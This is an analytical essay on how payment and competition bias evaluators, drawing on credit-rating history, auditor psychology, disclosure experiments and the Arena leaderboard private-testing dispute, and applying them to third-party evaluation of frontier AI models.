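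With five tries, a model that should fail passes more often than not, so letting the company choose which score to publish is worse than running a single evaluation. If the company published all five scores, readers could average them, and the average would be much better than a single score, with a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points.

A reader who knew that the company had picked the best of five reports could subtract about 6 points. But a published report looks the same whether or not the company withheld four others, so sensible readers will distrust every lone report, including those from companies that commissioned only one.

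A company gains little from shopping when evaluators measure precisely, because their results differ little when s is small. It also gains less when evaluators make the same mistakes, because it can exploit only the part of the error that differs between them. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the excess is half as large. AI evaluators who run the same public tests may well have correlated errors. But the error they share still affects every report, so five reports that agree will look like more evidence than they are.

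Repeating the chosen evaluation also works. The winning score was partly luck, and a new test of the same model is no more likely to be lucky than any other. In the example, a sixth evaluation that the company had to publish would have an expected score of 70.

In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this logic to explain the inflated credit ratings of the preceding years. Issuers, the borrowers who sell bonds and similar assets, had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain why ratings became inflated when they did. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that this happened because assets had become more complex. Rating agencies largely agree about a simple bond, so an issuer has little reason to seek another opinion. They disagree more about a complicated security, so the issuer can profit from the disagreement even if every agency is unbiased.

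Complexity can trigger shopping because a second opinion has to be worth its cost. Suppose a second opinion costs $200,000 and each extra point on the published score is worth $100,000 to the company. If s is 1 point, the second opinion adds about 0.56 points on average, worth $56,000, so the company won't buy it. If s is 5 points, it adds 2.8 points, worth about $280,000, so the company will. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, more competition between agencies makes the problem worse, because the issuer has more opinions to choose from. The model assumes that investors take the published rating more or less at face value. Investors who allowed for shopping would be harder to fool. Studies of actual bond ratings have also had to separate shopping from catering.

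Frontier models are at least as hard to judge as complex securities, and competent evaluators could easily disagree about them. For now, the small number of evaluators limits how many opinions a company can collect, but this limit will weaken as more evaluators enter the market. A company can also shop without commissioning several reports, by learning which evaluators are usually lenient and hiring one. Having the same evaluator repeat the test would not correct for its leniency.

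### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case in AI involves Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that one will beat the other. Arena also lets developers enter unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels. A developer can see each version's score and release the version it prefers, while the other scores stay private.

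In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted these private versions between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's separate vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The conference version adds that the provider with 27 versions then made one model public, and it ranked second.

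They also tried the tactic themselves. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They entered two copies of the same Cohere model without telling Arena that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

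Arena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical copies is just statistical noise, since their margins of error overlap. Each score had a margin of roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. Two copies of one model would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But this does not answer the objection, because a developer that publishes the best of many scores is exploiting that noise.

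The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the inflation. Arena estimates about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 scores is too high by about 2.25 standard deviations, so Arena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, smaller than in the experiment with identical copies. More votes reduce it further. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* show much larger gains, but they are less reliable. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, and Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily.

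Eleven points is a small difference in quality. On the usual rating scale, it means winning about 51.6% of contests instead of half. But where four models are within 17 points of each other, it could still change a model's rank by a place or two, and developers advertise their rankings.

Arena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, as a good test should. This is a fair point when the versions differ in quality, as Meta's presumably did. The winner's lead is then partly real and partly luck, in about equal parts if the versions' true quality varies as much as the measurement error does.

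In its first public response, Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing because it did not address cherry-picking. A developer can follow this rule and still cherry-pick by testing several models and releasing the one that scores highest.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about who could run private tests. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and found no private tests by academic labs. Arena says the policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone, and that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Even a policy that is open to everyone gives the most help to developers that can afford to build dozens of versions.

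Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including private ones, with no option to retract. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a developer test several versions and withdraw any of them. If a privately tested model is later released, Arena instead marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. This rule is broader than the one Arena promised in its 2025 reply, which applied only where a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Fresh votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but readers still can't tell how many versions the developer tried. The developer also benefits from the preliminary score in the meantime, often when a new model is getting the most attention.

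Fresh votes cannot correct for tuning a model to the voters either. Arena gives developers conversations from private tests, which they can use to improve their models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena conversations, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this result is little evidence of how people would vote, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. It is certainly weaker evidence than a trial on the real leaderboard would be. But if a model were tuned to produce answers that Arena's voters prefer, new voters would prefer them too, and its score would stay high.

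### When softening a report pays

Arena, which runs a popular AI leaderboard, reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026 by selling detailed performance analysis to AI labs and other companies, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). Some of the developers it ranks therefore also pay it. Nothing indicates that this has changed any scores, which come from public votes. But Arena, like any evaluator that depends on fees, could lose money by displeasing a customer.

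A simple calculation shows when such an evaluator would stay honest if it cared about nothing but its future income. Say that it has found a serious flaw. If it reports the flaw, the client leaves with probability q. The client supplies a share f of the evaluator's future income, so honesty costs the evaluator q × f of that income on average. If it gives the model a clean report instead, it keeps the client, but with probability p someone later proves the report false, and the evaluator loses all its business. The false report therefore costs p on average. The evaluator stays honest only if

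p ≥ q × f.

This model is deliberately simplified to show the effect of fee dependence. Let q be 50%. An evaluator with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each, so it reports the flaw if the chance of exposure is at least 10%. An evaluator that gets 80% of its income from one client reports that client's flaw only if the chance is at least 40%. If the actual chance is 15%, the first evaluator reports the flaw and the second does not, although both care only about money.

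The calculation leaves out several things that would make honesty harder. Exposure rarely destroys a whole business. If it cost the evaluator only half of its future income, both thresholds would double, to 20% and 80%. A harsh report may also frighten the other clients. If the other four were as likely to leave as the one that received the report, having five clients would protect the evaluator no better than having one.

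Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most people dislike lying, and some evaluators founded their organisations because they worry about AI. A reputation for harsh reports can attract clients who need to convince sceptical customers. A client may also hesitate to drop an evaluator if outsiders would notice and ask why, which lowers q.

The chance of exposure, p, is the weak point in AI evaluation, because much of the evidence is confidential and events may never test a wrong assurance about a rare disaster. If p is only 2% and q is 50%, no client can safely supply more than 4% of the evaluator's income, so the evaluator needs at least 25 clients of equal size. Only six companies made the December commitment to hire outside auditors. With q still at 50%, an evaluator that earned all its income from these six, in equal shares, would need a chance of exposure above 8%.

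A large firm with many other customers looks much safer by this measure. For a similar reason, financial regulators limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client. But f should be measured for whoever decides the report's conclusions. One AI company might supply a tiny share of a consulting group's income but nearly all the work of the team that evaluates it. If the team leader's bonus depends on keeping that client, the group's size doesn't help much.

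The calculation also applies to evaluators who charge nothing, if f stands for the share of an evaluator's future work that depends on one company's consent. A non-profit that studies unreleased models at two companies may depend on each for half of its work. If it lost one, it would lose no fees, but it would lose data, influence and probably some staff. With q at 50%, self-interest alone would keep it honest only if the chance of exposure were at least 25%. Refusing fees does not reduce f to zero, although evaluators like METR and Transluce plainly have motives other than self-interest.

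### What reputation can and cannot do

Roland Strausz's *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005) models a more elaborate version of this trade-off, in which a certifier resists bribes because taking one would put its future profits at risk. Those profits must be large enough to be worth protecting, so honest certification may require high prices, even higher than a monopolist would ordinarily charge. It also favours one large certifier over many small ones. The simple condition above leaves out this effect because it measures both losses as shares of the same income. A client that badly wants a clean report might offer far more than its usual fee, and an evaluator that barely breaks even has less to lose by accepting.

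Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet asked in *Rating the Raters* (2009) whether concern for its reputation would keep a rating agency honest. In their model it does if enough of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products bring in most of the money, the agency may earn investors' trust with strict ratings and then exploit it with lax ones. A strict early record is therefore good evidence of an AI evaluator's competence, but it doesn't show that the evaluator will stay strict, because one that planned to relax later would want to build the same record.

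Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro combined catering with shopping in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take ratings at face value, and also in booms, when few borrowers default and bad ratings seldom come to light. Competition between agencies can make matters worse because it lets issuers shop. Much like a boom, a long run of AI releases without a catastrophe would lower the chance that anyone exposes a careless report, whether that run was due to safe models or to luck.

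The conclusions of these models depend on their assumptions, but in all of them reputation is a weak safeguard when nobody can check the verdict, or when the income at stake is large compared with everything else the evaluator has to lose.

### How often clients press for a better verdict

Programme evaluators judge whether social programmes and public policies work, often for the organisation that runs or funds them. Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, surveyed a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, asking whether anyone with an important stake in an evaluation had ever pressed them to misrepresent its findings. Of those who replied, 42% said yes, and 70% of that group had faced such pressure more than once. They were usually asked to make the results look better than they thought the results were.

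Only 37% of the sample replied, and people who had faced pressure may have been more likely to answer. Even if none of the others had ever faced it, the figure for the whole sample would still be about 16%. The question covered whole careers, so the answers don't show what share of evaluations involves pressure. They also don't show how often evaluators gave in, because the question was only about being pressured. Still, the problem is not limited to the United States. Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016), which introduces a comparison with Britain, Germany and Switzerland, calls the results of studies from several countries worrying.

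Programme evaluators have some advantages over AI evaluators. They have far more potential clients, and other researchers can often study the same programme. There seems to be no comparable survey of AI evaluators. An anonymous one would be cheap, but the field has so few organisations that respondents might worry a client could identify them from their answers.

### Bias that the evaluator does not notice

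The honesty condition assumes that evaluators know the truth and then decide whether to report it. But psychologists have found that people's interests can change what they believe. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The auditor makes a series of small, defensible judgements in the client's favour without ever deciding to mislead anybody.

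Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people on one side of a deal believe their own slanted judgements. They compared participants' public judgements with their private ones, for which they had an incentive to be objective. Affiliation with one side biased both, and the two were consistent, which suggests that participants were not just saying what suited their side.

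*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which students received the same information about a fictional company that was up for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor for one of them. The auditors' public valuations favoured their own clients. The researchers then asked the auditors for private estimates of the company's true value and offered a reward for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher, on average, than the buyers' auditors.

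An evaluator who was only catering would have given an honest judgment at that point, because there was no longer a client to please and accuracy paid more. Most remedies for catering increase the penalty for a false report, so they will do much less to correct an evaluator who sincerely believes the report.

The bias also appeared among professionals. The same article describes a study in which 139 working auditors judged a set of ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and others imagined that an outside business dealing with the company had. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts. These auditors had no real client and nothing to gain, so even an imaginary tie was enough to affect their judgment.

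It is hard to know how far these results carry over to real evaluations. A student who plays an auditor for an hour has no colleagues to review the work and no professional standards to follow, but a real evaluator may have spent months among the client's engineers and may like them. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of its size.

The effect of the bias also depends on how much discretion the evaluator has. An evaluator has little discretion in an automatically graded test once it has fixed the questions and scoring, but a great deal when judging that a model's overall risk is low or deciding how much effort to spend trying to bring out a dangerous ability. If a model fails a hard task, an evaluator who expects it to be safe may stop there, while another may try ten more approaches. Deciding on the number of attempts before testing begins would help,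 because the evaluator could not stop when the result was convenient.

The bias can also work against the client. In the valuation experiment, people favoured whichever side they were on. Many AI evaluators come from a community that worries about catastrophic risk, and some depend on donors who share that worry. They could just as sincerely read ambiguous evidence as more alarming than it is. Rules that cover only ties to AI companies will not address this bias.

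### Disclosure

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, observes that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure, however much they otherwise differ. AI evaluators, including METR, also rely on disclosure.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. One student, the estimator, guessed the value of the coins after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for a more accurate guess. Another, the adviser, could examine the jar closely and suggested a value. In one version, the adviser also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, the adviser earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

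Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, guessing about $6 below it on average, compared with about $3 for those who did not know. But the advice was about $4 higher with disclosure, so their guesses were still higher, at about $18 rather than $17. Disclosure left the estimators earning less and the conflicted advisers earning more.

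The advisers' behaviour has two likely explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. Advisers may also feel that they have given fair warning and are now free to act in their own interest, which psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in follow-up studies, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and found further evidence that disclosure can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

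Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. They remain sceptical because disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real conflicts usually produce sincere but biased advice, which is harder to discount.

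In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) used the coin-jar experiment again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They again found that disclosure could make the problem worse, and also that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second finding may not apply to AI evaluation. Competition rewarded accuracy in the experiment because clients wanted accurate advice, but an AI company may want a favourable report, so competition for its business could reward leniency.

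Disclosure can do more good when people are able to avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest tended to avoid them when they could, so that they would have nothing to disclose. A disclosure rule gives an AI evaluator another reason to turn down shares in a client or a job offer during an assessment, but the evaluator can't turn down access to the model it is assessing.

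The coin experiments also left out an important audience, critics who could investigate the advisers. When METR disclosed that one of its evaluators had been discussing a job with Anthropic, Bak-Coleman used the disclosure to criticise both the arrangement and the standard that allowed it. Most readers will not know how much to discount a report because its author was in job talks, but a few informed critics can investigate and object publicly. Their attention raises p in the honesty condition.

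In the 2011 follow-up studies, people corrected for biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. The equivalent for AI would be a second report on the same model, by an evaluator without the first evaluator's ties to the developer. But the second evaluator would also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

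## Payment by the party being judged: the record of credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, use letter grades that run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB down to D for a borrower in default. Most grades have three steps, called notches, such as A+, A and A-. (Moody's uses slightly different symbols.) Bonds graded BBB- or better are "investment grade", and the rest are speculative, or junk.

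Many investors can't ignore a rating they disagree with. Many pension funds and money market funds could hold only investment-grade bonds, and the capital banks and insurers had to set aside for a bond varied with its rating (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). A company with a poor rating therefore has fewer potential lenders and pays more interest.

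### Why agencies began charging borrowers

John Moody put the first ratings on sale in a printed volume in April 1909. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt found in *The Value of Ratings* (2024) that bond yields moved in response, although no law or mandate required investors to use the ratings. For about six decades, the agencies earned most of their money from the people who read their ratings.

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974. One likely reason was the spread of cheap photocopying, which let one subscriber share ratings with many people who paid nothing. The economist Lawrence White, whom Becker and Milbourn cite, noted that the two changes coincided. Issuers also had more reason to pay after the railway company Penn Central collapsed in 1970, because nervous investors wanted reassurance about other borrowers. In 1975 the Securities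 and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began designating agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. This came too late to explain the switch, but it gave the designated agencies steadier demand.

The fee is small compared with what a better rating is worth. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. At the full rate, a rating for a $500 million bond would cost $212,500. If a better rating cut the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, the company would save $500,000 a year.

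### S&P before and after the switch

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared both agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P began charging too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category and lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 10 basis points. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

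A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. But the comparison doesn't show which agency was right, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this reading. It finds that agencies became relatively better at predicting default once issuers paid them. One possible reason is that paying issuers also hand over confidential information. But better information should lower some ratings and raise others, and it doesn't easily explain why only the bonds with the most at stake moved up.

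More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, Disney took out a $2.25 billion loan of this kind. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A- could have cost it about $225,000 a year. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) used such differences in cost to test whether agencies hesitate when a downgrade would hurt the client more, and found that they do. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade made it about 26% less likely, reducing its probability from roughly 2.6% to 1.9% per quarter. The reluctance was greatest for clients who were potentially the most profitable.

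This test is stronger than a comparison of borrowers because it can follow the same loan over time as the cost of the next downgrade changes. Herpfer and Maturana also found the same pattern among companies that were hit by a dramatic fall in commodity prices and had little chance of hiding their troubles from the agencies. They acknowledge that someone could propose a different innocent explanation for each test, but think no single one is likely to fit them all.

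### What more competition did

Regulators long hoped that more competition would improve ratings, and Fitch's growth let researchers test this. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used data from 1995 to 2006 to compare the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave in industries where Fitch had a larger share with those they gave where its share was smaller.

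Where Fitch had a larger share, its rivals' ratings were higher. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with company ratings that were 0.19 notches higher on average, equivalent to an extra notch for about one company in five. The estimate falls to about one in nine when each company is compared only with itself over time, and for individual bonds it is about one in 17.

The ratings also became less informative. In one calculation, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which counts against the explanation that defaults in those industries were harder to predict.

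Evaluator shopping probably can't explain the result either. S&P and Moody's rated essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refused to pay, so an issuer could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't avoid the other two. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, giving the agencies less reason to protect it.

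Vehicle inspections provide a second test of whether competition makes inspectors lenient. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. But they can keep a repair customer by passing a car that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

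Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, which Bennett and colleagues equate to passing one more car out of every 100 that should fail. This is a small effect, but its pattern suggests cheating:

- It was absent at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose.
- It was strong for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer cars.
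- New garages were stricter than established ones if they had no competitor nearby, but each competitor raised their pass rate about four times as much.

The finding about new garages matters for AI evaluation because many evaluators are new and need their first clients. The finding about older cars is more encouraging. It suggests that a test can give honest results if it is hard to manipulate, even when the tester wants to please the customer. New York's inspectors audited every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences that year, so the leniency persisted despite enforcement.

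### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from the repayments on a large number of home loans. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pools such securities or other debts and divides the pool into slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and reach the top one only after wiping out the tranches below it, so a pool of risky debts can produce a very safe top tranche, as long as the debts don't all default together.

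An example with invented numbers shows how much that condition matters. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and a bond that defaults pays nothing. The top tranche loses money only if more than 20 bonds default. If defaults are independent, it has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of losing money. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each bond has a 55% chance of default in a slump and a 5% chance otherwise. Each bond still has a 10% chance of default overall, but the top tranche now has about a 1 in 10 chance of losing money. An agency could therefore estimate every bond's default risk correctly and still badly misjudge the risk of the AAA tranche.

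American house prices fell across the country from 2006, and many of these ratings proved worthless. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those it rated AAA in 2006, it later downgraded 83%. A Senate inquiry found that the agencies had cut more than 90% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk. (Subprime loans are loans to borrowers with weak credit.)

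The downgrades were also unusually severe. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz counted more than 2,000 in November 2007 alone, including 500 tranches downgraded by more than 10 notches. The published version, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), lists about $520 billion in write-downs by banks, insurers and asset managers.

The way agencies rated CDOs gave a lot of influence to the banks that designed and sold them. According to Griffin and Tang's 2009 working paper, these banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. A CDO's sale usually depended on getting particular ratings. If the bank and the agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and possibly use another agency's rating.

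Griffin and Tang obtained one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and compared the share of each that the agency rated AAA with the share its own model supported. The agency adjusted the model's result upward in 84% of cases. The adjustment added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share and was largest where the model was least favourable. For the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. It adjusted almost nothing in the fifth with the highest results.

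The CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, as Griffin and Tang (2012) confirmed in the published version, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* This suggests that the adjustments did not reflect sound judgement about something the model left out. Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, about 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own standard for AA. After correcting for both the adjustments and the failure to apply the AAA standard, they concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for BBB, the lowest investment-grade category.

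### Wrong models, large clients or bad rules

The agencies blamed an event that almost nobody had foreseen, and an honest analyst could have assumed, as their models did, too little chance of a nationwide housing slump. But a shared mistake does not easily explain what Griffin and Tang (2011) found in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* when they compared two departments of the same agency. The department that rated new CDOs had different financial incentives from the one that monitored them afterwards, and it made more favourable assumptions. The CDOs for which it had been more generous were more likely to be downgraded.

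In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Douglas Lucas (2023) makes the best case that incompetence, rather than the pursuit of fees, kept ratings too high. He points out that almost nobody issued new subprime securities after mid-2007, so S&P had no new fees to win by keeping old ratings high, yet it kept them high. In April 2008, analysts at UBS expected 292 of 400 bonds in a widely watched set of indices to lose some principal. S&P still rated about a third of those 292 investment grade, and 24 of them AAA. Lucas concludes that S&P had become bad at credit analysis after decades in which it could make money without being good at it.

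This shows that removing the fee would not have made the ratings accurate immediately, but not that fees were harmless. An agency that has overrated thousands of securities may be slow to correct itself for other reasons, including embarrassment and fear of lawsuits, and its analysts may still believe the judgements they first made under commercial pressure. Lucas also thinks the issuer-pays model helped cause the loss of skill. The essay relies partly on UBS forecasts that Lucas published at the time, so it is not a neutral comparison, although the forecasts proved right or even too optimistic.

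Large clients probably made matters worse. A company may issue bonds only occasionally, but a few investment banks brought the agencies a steady flow of mortgage securities. Herpfer and Maturana cite several studies that found agencies gave more optimistic ratings to asset-backed securities from large clients that provided more business. Jerome Fons, a managing director at Moody's until August 2007, later testified that much of the blame lay with issuer-pays and rating shopping, according to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*.

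The evidence on ratings shopping is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that issuers had picked the most generous agency. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one. The two agencies often disagreed about the risks in a CDO but approved AAA tranches of the same size. This looks more like catering, with each agency adjusting its rating to match its competitor's.

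Regulation gave investors a reason to accept inflated ratings too. If a rule lets a bank hold less capital against a AAA security, the bank benefits from the rating even if it doubts the rating is right. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that such rules probably distorted ratings more than who paid for them did. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades.

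These explanations are largely compatible. The models left room for judgement, large clients gave the agencies a reason to use it in their favour, and the rules gave investors less reason to reject ratings they didn't trust. Regulation alone cannot explain why S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's in the 1970s just after S&P began charging issuers, or why downgrades are rarer when they cost the client more.

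### Reform and the dispute over private credit

After 2008, governments regulated the agencies much more closely. Langenbucher (2026) summarises the changes in *AI Gatekeepers*. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 expanded the SEC's supervision, required internal controls, tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and made agencies publish statistics on how their ratings had performed. It also tried to make it easier for investors to sue for fraud, but this had little effect. The European Union required agencies to register and disclose their methods. It later made rotation of agencies mandatory in some cases and made agencies liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct.

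Governments also reduced their reliance on ratings. Lucas notes that American bank regulation no longer uses them, and that insurance regulators no longer use them to set capital requirements for mortgage-backed securities. But the Federal Reserve's rules for buying bonds during the pandemic still referred explicitly to the major agencies' ratings, according to *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a defence of the agencies from the Progressive Policy Institute.

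Issuers still generally choose and pay the agency, despite proposals to have a public board assign raters. Penalties may also have had little effect. S&P paid $1.5 billion in 2015 to settle a government lawsuit over its mortgage ratings, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that such settlements reduced catering to corporate borrowers. Their data end in 2016, which leaves little time for a change to show, though the pattern had been stable since 2001. Some evidence suggests that regulation helps. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that stronger regulatory pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win market share.

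The argument is now about private credit, loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies. Life insurers hold a lot of this debt, and a rating can determine how much capital they need. Often only the parties to the deal see the rating. In November 2025, UBS's chairman, Colm Kelleher, warned that insurers were shopping for favourable ratings and compared the situation to the subprime years. American state insurance regulators adopted a procedure, effective from January 2026, that lets their analysts challenge a rating when the analysts' view of the risk differs from it by three notches or more.

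A difference of three notches doesn't prove that the agency is wrong, and a smaller agency may know a specialised loan better than a regulator does. But outsiders have very little evidence to settle the question. With a public bond, they can compare the rating with the market price, the issuer's accounts and other agencies' ratings. They can't make most of these checks when the rating is private and the loan never trades.

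### The case for issuer-paid ratings

For ordinary companies, issuer-paid ratings have remained useful. Catering made a modest difference in the studies above, but ratings still separated stronger companies from weaker ones. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements*, found that big investors bought shares around upgrades by issuer-paid agencies but did not respond to those agencies' downgrades. They sold around downgrades by Egan-Jones, a smaller agency paid by investors. Investors may trust good news more from issuer-paid agencies, despite those agencies' reason to exaggerate it, because the agencies also see information that others don't.

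However, ratings aren't equally reliable for every product. Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Only 0.49% of A-rated municipal bonds defaulted, and no A-rated government bonds did. A-rated corporate bonds defaulted more often, and structured products such as CDOs did worse still. An agency's good record with one kind of product is weak evidence about its ratings of a newer one, even if it uses the same letters for both.

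Agencies paid by investors are the most direct comparison for agencies paid by issuers. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which sells its ratings to subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect a coming default, and Moody's preference for stable ratings did not fully explain the delay. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers more accurately by risk.

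An investor-paid agency may even improve its competitors' ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…*, studied how S&P's ratings of companies changed after Egan-Jones began covering them too. The sample included 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in credit risk, according to CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study, and S&P seemed to react only when Egan-Jones gave a lower rating. Fitch's growth had the opposite effect, so an extra competitor seems to help when it has a reason to point out problems but hurt when it wants the same clients.

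However, Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared investor-paid Egan-Jones with the three large issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced consistently more accurate ratings. S&P was more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was about as accurate or less so. Accuracy evidently depends on the agencies' skills and methods as well as on who pays them.

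Investors also have their own interests. One who owns a bond may want a high rating, while one who has bet against it wants a low one. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know which way its clients had bet. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the firm's founder and main analyst, Sean Egan, had learned of a client's position in at least three cases. The post also presents an experiment in which business students played rating analysts. The students gave higher or lower ratings depending on which would benefit an important client. The bias was weaker when they knew that sophisticated investors followed the company.

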